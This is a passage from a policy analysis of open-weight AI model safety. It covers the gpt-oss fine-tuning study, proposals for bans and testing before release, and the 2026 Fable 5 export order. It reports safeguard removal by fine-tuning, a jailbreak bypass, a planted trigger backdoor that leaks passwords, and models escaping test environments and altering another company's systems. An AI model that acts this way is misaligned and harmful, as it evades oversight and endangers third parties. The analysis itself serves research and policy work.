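Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and of open-weight models that anyone could already download, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The comparison used a version of o3 trained to comply with every request.

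| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of a biological threat | lower | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | lower | clearly higher |
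| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

Tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, were the main outside check. The modified model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Unlike in biology, training had no refusals to remove, because the original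 model had never refused these tasks.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already possible. They say the results were one factor in OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study also helps to explain why filtering appeared to fail in gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several of its biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without this reduction, and found no noticeable difference in biology. Halving some of the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, so the result is weak evidence about thorough filtering.

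### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in their study, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so the study understates what an attacker could do with those models. Doing both would probably shrink gpt-oss's lead, so the omission does not undermine the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

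Other weaknesses in the study could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were fairly small, the model worked with simple tools, and the researchers did not put the filtered-out biology documents back into its training. A patient attacker might improve on all three. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the study did not measure how much the model would help a real novice.

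Another problem with the comparison with o3 is that two models with equal scores can pose different risks. Customers could not normally use the fully compliant version of o3, and OpenAI could watch for attempts to get around the ordinary version's safeguards. With gpt-oss, anyone able to repeat the training would have the modified model permanently and in private. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem, and gpt-oss outscored them on one test that is fairly close to laboratory work, even before the researchers modified it.

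Judging each release only by what it adds can also let the overall danger grow unnoticed. Suppose ten developers, one after another, publish a model that scores three points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say its own release changed little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

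Despite these limits, the study answered a question that counting refusals cannot answer. It also stated its assumptions about the attacker, its comparisons and its known gaps, so others could dispute them.

### How many developers publish such tests

Few other developers appear to have done the same. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety tests. It notes that Meta generally did not publish figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

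Casper and colleagues later looked at organisations that had released a general-purpose model between January and October 2025. They took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular model. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. They also examined image and video models, chosen because people often use them to make deepfakes, and none of these came with a tampering test.

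The count measures only what developers disclose, and a developer may run tests and keep the results private. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open weights. A published test that shows a safeguard failing could also embarrass the developer that paid for it. Their count stops in October 2025, but in the version of their paper published in March 2026, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

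## The case for a ban and the alternatives proposed

Few developers publish tampering tests, so a government usually has little evidence when deciding what to do about a new open-weight model. It could require that evidence before release or forbid release altogether.

### Why some people want to forbid release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models might be so dangerous that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits, at least at first. Much of the argument rests on the fact that nobody can undo publication. A government can reverse a mistaken delay after the public has missed some months of benefits, but it cannot get back weights it wrongly allowed to be released, and whoever has them can remove the safeguards.

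Seger and colleagues also doubted that the good record of open-source software carries over to AI. When somebody finds a flaw in a published program, its maintainers can usually fix it and send out an update, so publicizing flaws tends to help defenders. The same isn't true of weaknesses in the human immune system, which nobody can fix by sending out an update.

Attack seems most likely to outpace defence in biology, and this is more worrying because open-weight models catch up quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one Chinese open-weight model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July CAISI judged another comparable to a US model about six months older. In six to eight months, defenders with early access to a hosted model could repair many software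 flaws before an equally capable open-weight model appeared, but they could not develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine if Dario Amodei is right that defence would take years.

This reasoning supports banning models with a particular dangerous ability, but not stopping the spread of models without it, which Amodei, writing for Anthropic, calls "a public good".

### What a ban would cost and whom it would bind

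Opponents of a ban point first to how widely businesses use open weights. A congressional report in November 2026 examined American companies' reliance on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the report's figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. US models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. These figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines, but OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually sensitive to price, so its traffic is a rough guide to the whole market.

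Companies also have reasons other than price to use open models. Airbnb told the investigators that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility", and the company behind the Cursor programming tool built its own model on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July says that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

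A narrow ban would leave most of these benefits intact. A customer-service assistant does not need information on how to modify a virus, and a start-up that wants a cheap model rarely needs the most capable one. Security teams such as Hugging Face's are the main exception, because they want models as good as the ones attackers use.

A second objection is that a ban in one country adds little safety if people can download an equally capable model from another. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt whichever open models are available.

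People who intend to commit a crime are also unlikely to obey a ban. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disputes that this makes a ban useless. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he opposes a blanket ban but wants to outlaw models that fail a safety assessment. He compares the objection to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", and points out that many countries restrict guns anyway. He also expects a ban to make dangerous models harder to get, because users depend on download sites such as Hugging Face or cloud companies such as Amazon, and US law can reach both.

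He probably underestimates how easy it is to copy and move weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder, because an ordinary computer has far less than a terabyte of fast memory, so rules for cloud companies might stop people without specialised equipment from using it. The rules would do much less to restrict a small model that runs on a laptop. A ban would therefore work best before anyone had published the weights, and it would work only against developers the government could reach.

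### Evidence on uplift

How much harm a ban would prevent depends on how much models help people who want to cause it, and direct evidence on this is scarce. The most careful study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised laboratory trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. About half could use language models, and the others used the internet without them. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

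The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the whole workflow (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8 percent with models and 55.3 percent without. People with models were also likely to get further through the intermediate steps.

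When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects or about people with some training.

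The trial also tested models from mid-2025, now well over a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Demonstrations with newer models are a poor substitute. MacCarthy describes one in which a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed, how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but the demonstration did not show that its answer would have worked in a laboratory.

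Developers expressed more concern in their own 2026 assessments, particularly about hacking. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful, but it also gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos 5. Amodei worries about what "sufficiently capable models" may be able to do in biology, and wants tests to settle the question.

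The case for restrictions rests on somewhat different evidence in hacking and biology. Developers report that models have strong hacking abilities, but defenders can use the same abilities. Defence looks much harder in biology, though the one laboratory trial found no clear uplift.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has come closest to forbidding deployment of a leading model with two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone.

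The government acted on a report from what it called a trusted partner. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon, whose researchers had found what the government considered a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. If the government was right, the safeguards separating the public product from the restricted one had failed, and anyone in the world with an account might have been able to use a hacking tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

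Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account, saying that the letter had not explained the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

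In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least powerful models. If so, the Amazon researchers had found a real bypass that added almost nothing to what people could already do. However, much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back.

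The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning about the hacking abilities of this class of model, now had to argue that models already on the market could do the same things. The article also gave some support to Anthropic's claim that no provider can prevent every jailbreak. About a year earlier, participants in a public challenge had broken one of the company's specialised defences after five days and roughly 3,700 hours of combined work.

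On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

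Anthropic published its side of the terms. Besides training a new classifier to block the reported technique, it promised to:

- give government testers early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
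- help to write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they already thought that about the old ones, the order is harder to justify on technical grounds, though officials may have cared more about gaining influence over future releases.

The order also affected companies it did not name. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, but it objected to making this process the long-term default. At a G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

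The legal basis remains uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule that lets the Commerce Department require licences for particular exports. An essay in Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to its server and receives an answer. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules and notices, so other developers could not easily tell what standard they had to meet.

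The order took effect within hours because both models were hosted, but it could not have recalled published weights. It also shows why a ban needs a severity threshold. Every hosted model has some jailbreak, so a ban triggered by any jailbreak would amount to a ban on deployment.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The next dispute began on 16 July, when Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy from Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that in the previous year the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories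 on its Entity List. The listing would have required American companies to get a licence to use those laboratories' models.

On 24 July technology companies responded with the letter on Microsoft's website, urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that companies have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying, but asked for specific legal remedies instead of broad restrictions. They also wanted the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to give researchers and start-ups more computing power. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

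Google, Meta and OpenAI were among them, although they also sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

In his reply on 27 July, Amodei also rejected a ban. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or terrorists, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models for its own army and police, a danger that is the same whether or not the weights are public.

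He proposed three measures instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that broad access favours defenders and rejected the industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The reply did not end suspicion about Anthropic's motives. Critics had already warned that rules for open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release anything. They included David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The same criticism applies to mandatory tests, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Amodei partly anticipated this by favouring proposals that would exempt less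 capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined his proposals, thought regulation should focus more on capability, risk and enforceable controls than on openness, and that institutions must also adapt to the wide availability of powerful AI tools.

The reply leaves open the harder question of what happens to a model that fails the test. If testers assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, a model with a dangerous ability will probably fail if its developer wants to publish the weights. A mandatory test with consequences for failure would then prevent the release of the most capable open models. Amodei thinks testing should decide this, and mentions removable modules as one method that might let such a model pass. He and the signatories therefore largely agree about ordinary models and disagree mainly about models at or near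 the frontier.

By November the government had not restricted Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites when they use Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would not affect anyone who uses a model to cause harm.

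### Tests before release

Testing has wide support as an alternative to a blanket ban because it assesses what a model can do. The United States already has a voluntary review programme for advanced models, but MacCarthy notes that it apparently leaves out those with open weights, which he finds indefensible. Meta, for example, plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly than its closed predecessor. He wants the United States to require a safety review of every model sold there, foreign or domestic, partly because this would give China a reason to cooperate.

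*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power suits hosted models, but for open weights it would have to be used before publication, when it may be hardest to show imminent danger.

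After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would leave stricter state laws in force and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Industry opposition also continued. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

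American courts could also limit a licensing system. It is unclear whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers model weights, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that lawmakers build in safeguards for speech either way. Courts have traditionally been suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish, so a licensing law would probably be more likely to survive if it included clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

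### Tiered openness

A developer could give different groups different degrees of access to a model instead of choosing between a closed service and a public download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose deciding how openly to release a model by assessing its risks and whether its developer has shown it to be safe. A developer might publish a weak model immediately, but give outside researchers supervised access to a dangerous one. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, proposes combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society.

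Preparing for misuse is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model. If laboratories that make DNA to order check what their customers request, or hospitals detect an outbreak sooner, the same model can do less damage. Unlike rules on future releases, such measures also protect against models that developers have already published.

Tiered access preserves many of the research benefits but does little for a small company that wants a cheap model of its own. A leak by any one recipient would also have the same effect as publication. If a developer gives the weights to 50 universities and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the risks are independent. Giving researchers deep access to a model on the developer's own servers avoids most of this risk but gives them less freedom.

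### Export controls and liability

Export controls work poorly on weights that are already public. An essay in Just Security explains that a developer subject to such controls would have to check who its users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging each model separately. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.

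Chips are the most obvious such point, because training a leading model takes a great many of them. But the controls have had gaps. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. In November the department tried to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and members of Congress pushed to add stricter rules to the annual defence bill. Even perfect chip controls would only delay the next generation of Chinese models, and would not affect models already in circulation or new ones from American companies.

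China may itself restrict access to its open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the country's October proposal for export rules as a signal that Beijing could stop the models from leaving the country, though it has not yet chosen to do so. If it did, the argument that an American ban would merely send users to Chinese models would be much weaker.

Liability lets victims sue after harm has happened. Two of the bills that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. A developer that expects to pay for foreseeable damage has a reason to test its model and to withhold it if the tests go badly, and the government doesn't have to decide in advance which models are safe.

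Liability works better for moderate harms than for extreme ones. A company with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so liability for $100 billion in damage deters it no more than liability for $1 billion. With open weights, the court would also have to divide blame between the developer and the person who removed the safeguards, who may be impossible to find. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) places more responsibility on firms that provide access to models, but that leaves out people who run a model on their own machines.

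These measures address different gaps, and a government could combine them. Only a test before release, with the power to act on a bad result, can stop a particular dangerous model from becoming permanently available. Chip controls affect who can build the next dangerous model, and liability gives developers a reason to be careful with models below the test's threshold.

### Bans motivated by fear of losing control

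Several recent proposals would restrict AI because their supporters fear that a very capable system might act against human wishes, resist being shut down, or improve itself faster than people can follow. These concerns have little to do with misuse. Crowell & Moring's survey includes three such proposals, which would affect both hosted and open-weight models.

| Proposal | Main rule | Would resistance to misuse meet the concern? |
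|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Mostly not |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned | No models capable of redesigning and improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, planned | Companies must be able to shut down their AI systems | No, and a developer could not shut down published copies |

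A safeguard against misuse offers little protection when the dangerous behaviour starts with the model. MacCarthy describes two such incidents and mentions no malicious user in either. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because a contractor had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems.

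Removing an ability may help somewhat more than training refusals, because a model that cannot hack for a user cannot hack on its own initiative either. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lists the ability to enter secured systems without permission among its criteria for superintelligence, and a model that truly could not hack would not meet that criterion. But the bill's other criteria include speeding up AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. A developer could remove all of a model's knowledge of viruses and computer intrusion without affecting either of these abilities. Someone who supports a ban for these reasons could accept that a model fully resists misuse and still oppose its release or creation.

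## What a safeguard would have to show before release

If the only objection to releasing a model is that criminals might use it, the developer could answer that objection by showing that a safeguard works. Several proposals describe what the developer would have to show.

### Proposals for conditional release

*Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post from 2023, borrows a procedure from cryptography. Researchers who find a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme normally tell the affected parties first, give them time to fix it, and only then publish the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a common method of checking that data has not changed, users had 90 days to stop relying on it. The post suggests a similar procedure for open-weight models:

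1. Evaluators look for serious new harms the model could enable. They may fine-tune it and combine it with any tool its users will have, including the best hosted models.
2. They disclose the dangerous abilities they find.
3. The developer works with the affected parties until society can withstand everyone having the model. If the model writes convincing phishing emails, for instance, somebody has to provide a free tool that reliably detects them.
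4. Once somebody certifies that these defences are good enough, the developer may publish the weights.

Under this procedure, Meta could have published Llama 2 straight away, because the post's author saw no significant new harm in it. A developer could never publish a model that enabled a catastrophe nobody could defend against.

Unlike a cryptographer, the developer of a model could not set a deadline. The post's author concedes that everyone else would therefore have little reason to hurry, and suggests fining companies that neglect their part. The post leaves open who would do the evaluating and certifying. The author endorsed the plan only about 50 percent, mainly because evaluators might miss harms that millions of users with equally good tools would later find.

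One commenter replied that the procedure would in effect ban open release, because nobody can rule out every new harm when the test allows any tool, and small developers could not afford the evaluation. The author answered that the rule would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That protects small developers, but large ones would still have to rule out every possible harm.

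Marginal-risk analysis, which Kapoor and colleagues developed for open models in 2024, makes the task more manageable by comparing a release with what people can already do without it. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar policy. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open models, DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models, but not the best closed ones, needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed models in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must confirm a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights. It judges access through its website and API separately.

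Thresholds based on rival models can move even when the danger stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model that hacks as well as the best closed ones. If a rival then publishes a slightly better open model, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest category, although it can do as much damage as before. The rule is reasonable for DeepSeek, because holding the model back would no longer protect anyone. But it offers no protection against the first developer to publish.

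The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes to encourage American releases by giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes a model can be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, but admits that the range of such models may be narrow.

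All these proposals need a way to present the evidence. Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case, a structured argument that connects precise claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them. *Thoughts on open source AI* describes three arguments that a developer might make in a safety case: the system is too weak to do serious damage, it will not try to, or its surroundings will stop it from succeeding. With open weights, the second argument largely fails because users can retrain the model, and the third is much harder to make because the model can be used anywhere in the world. That leaves the developer to show that the dangerous ability is missing or hard to restore, or that society can cope with it.

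### Six conditions and sixteen open problems

For a safeguard that removes an ability, the argument comes down to six conditions:

- The dangerous ability is absent, or costly to restore.
- This remains true when the model has search and other tools.
- The model's ordinary abilities survive.
- The result holds for models as large as the strongest ones.
- Outsiders can verify it.
- It lasts as training gets cheaper.

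Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for open-weight models. The table matches each problem with the condition it affects most.

| Open problem | Condition |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of harm data filtering can prevent | Absent or costly to restore |
| How to filter more languages, media and data for larger models | Holds at full size |
| When abilities emerge from harmless training data | Holds at full size |
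| How to make unlearning resist tampering | Absent or costly to restore |
| How to change a model's beliefs without side effects | Ordinary abilities survive |
| How to stop a model from retrieving harmful information | Holds with search and tools |
| How to build rigorous standard tests for tampering | Outsiders can verify |
| Which modifications a worst-case test should include | Absent or costly to restore |
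| How to find the most informative attacks and defences | Absent or costly to restore |
| How to evaluate thousands of models | Outsiders can verify |
| How easily users could reconstruct the hidden part of a split model | None directly |
| How to make split models faster and cheaper | None directly |
| Whether hardware locks or encryption are practical | None directly |
| How to make watermarks survive modification | Outsiders can verify |
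| How to trace which model another one came from | Outsiders can verify |
| How to prove what a model was trained on | Outsiders can verify |

The three problems marked "none directly" concern partial release, which would give a developer more time to collect evidence before publishing. No problem on the list deals directly with falling training costs.

### Showing that the ability is gone

The most convincing evidence for the first condition would be a comparison with a model that never had the ability. Testers would attack both models in the same way, and the safeguarded model should recover the ability no faster than the other model learns it. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for the ability to use Korean, and it exposed knowledge that ordinary tests had missed. Training a second large model would be expensive, but a smaller pair trained in the same way could provide partial evidence.

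If the ability is hard but not impossible to restore, the developer should compare the easiest known attack with the easiest other way to get the same help. Casper and colleagues note that people can also weaken a model's safety by deleting some of its weights, storing the weights less precisely or merging the model with another. They add that researchers have not yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

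Testing a safeguard against users who have search tools requires a different experiment, with people as well as models. Suppose volunteers with only a search engine complete 20 percent of the stages of a harmless project that resembles dangerous work, and volunteers who also have an unfiltered model complete 50 percent. If volunteers with the filtered model complete 25 percent, filtering has removed 25 of the 30 percentage points that the model added. If they complete 45 percent, filtering has removed only five points, even if the filtered model does poorly when questioned directly.

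Passing this test at release would not guarantee that the model stays safe. *Thoughts on open source AI* points out that an open model might be harmless when combined with today's best hosted model but dangerous when combined with next year's. The developer can't test the model with tools that don't exist yet, so the safety case has to allow for them.

### Usefulness and size

For the third condition, the developer has to compare the protected model with an otherwise identical model without the protection. The comparison has to include performance in neighbouring fields and how easily honest users can fine-tune each model. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out data on one field might weaken abilities in another, and that changing one of a model's beliefs can affect related ones. These losses also reduce safety, because customers will choose a different model if they find the protected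 one noticeably worse.

The fourth condition is far from being met. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, so each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 250 times as many. Its estimate for the closed model Grok 4 is about 22,000 times the *Deep Ignorance* figure, though it labels that estimate speculative.

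Nobody can repeat every experiment at that scale. A developer could instead measure how much an attack costs at several smaller sizes, predict the cost for the full model before training it, and then check the result. A correct prediction would be good evidence that the trend holds. An error would be costly, and could happen if larger models, which learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether they do.

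### Checks by outsiders

Governments already test open-weight models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or offensive operations.

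Such tests do little to prevent harm once a model's weights are public, because a bad result can no longer stop the release. In July the British institute planned to test Kimi K3 at that stage. Outside testers would need the model before release, with permission to fine-tune it and publish their findings. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

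Testers also can't learn everything from a model's behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in an open Qwen model. A particular trigger made the model leak a project's passwords and keys, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its developer published. A signature would also let users confirm that they have the version the testers examined.

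A developer that claims to have filtered its data faces a similar problem, because it may not want to show anyone the data. In principle, cryptography could let it prove that it left out certain material without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that such proofs work best for simple claims and today require far too much computation for training runs with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of data. For now, an auditor working inside the company under a confidentiality agreement seems more practical.

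After release, outsiders would want to know whether altered copies have regained the dangerous ability. A watermark built into a model can help trace copies, but it can disappear when somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of these comparisons.

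### Cheaper training

A safeguard that is expensive to remove today will be cheaper to remove later. If the cost halved every year, a safeguard that cost $1 million to remove at release would cost about $31,000 to remove after five years. For removal to still cost $1 million by then, it would have to cost $32 million at release. The actual rate of decline is uncertain, and better methods of attack could make it faster.

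Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the leading models within a year. The need for expensive hardware is therefore only a temporary obstacle.

The model itself can also become more capable. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised. Another commenter on the 2023 post worried that such advances could suddenly make a published model dangerous, and guessed the chance was perhaps 1 to 5 percent. A regulator could have a hosted model retested every year but can decide only once whether to allow the release of open weights, so the test before release has to leave a margin for several years of progress.

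### When another developer publishes

Even a developer that met all six conditions could not by itself keep the ability from the public, because someone else might publish an equally capable model without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open models without presenting comparable evaluations. How much time one developer's safeguard can gain depends on how quickly others catch up.

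Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better, so a near tie counted as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The gap in Epoch AI's combined score for general ability averaged 8 points. Epoch also found that the best score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Four months is therefore probably near the low end. Epoch says the true gap may also be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

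UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short, specialised tasks as a closed model from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. The institute warned that these results don't show how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April. By October, Epoch put the hacking lag at six to seven months.

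### How many months a safeguard buys

The lag behind closed models is easy to mistake for the time that a safeguard buys. The time gained runs from the day the protected model comes out until somebody breaks its safeguard or publishes an equal model without one, whichever happens first:

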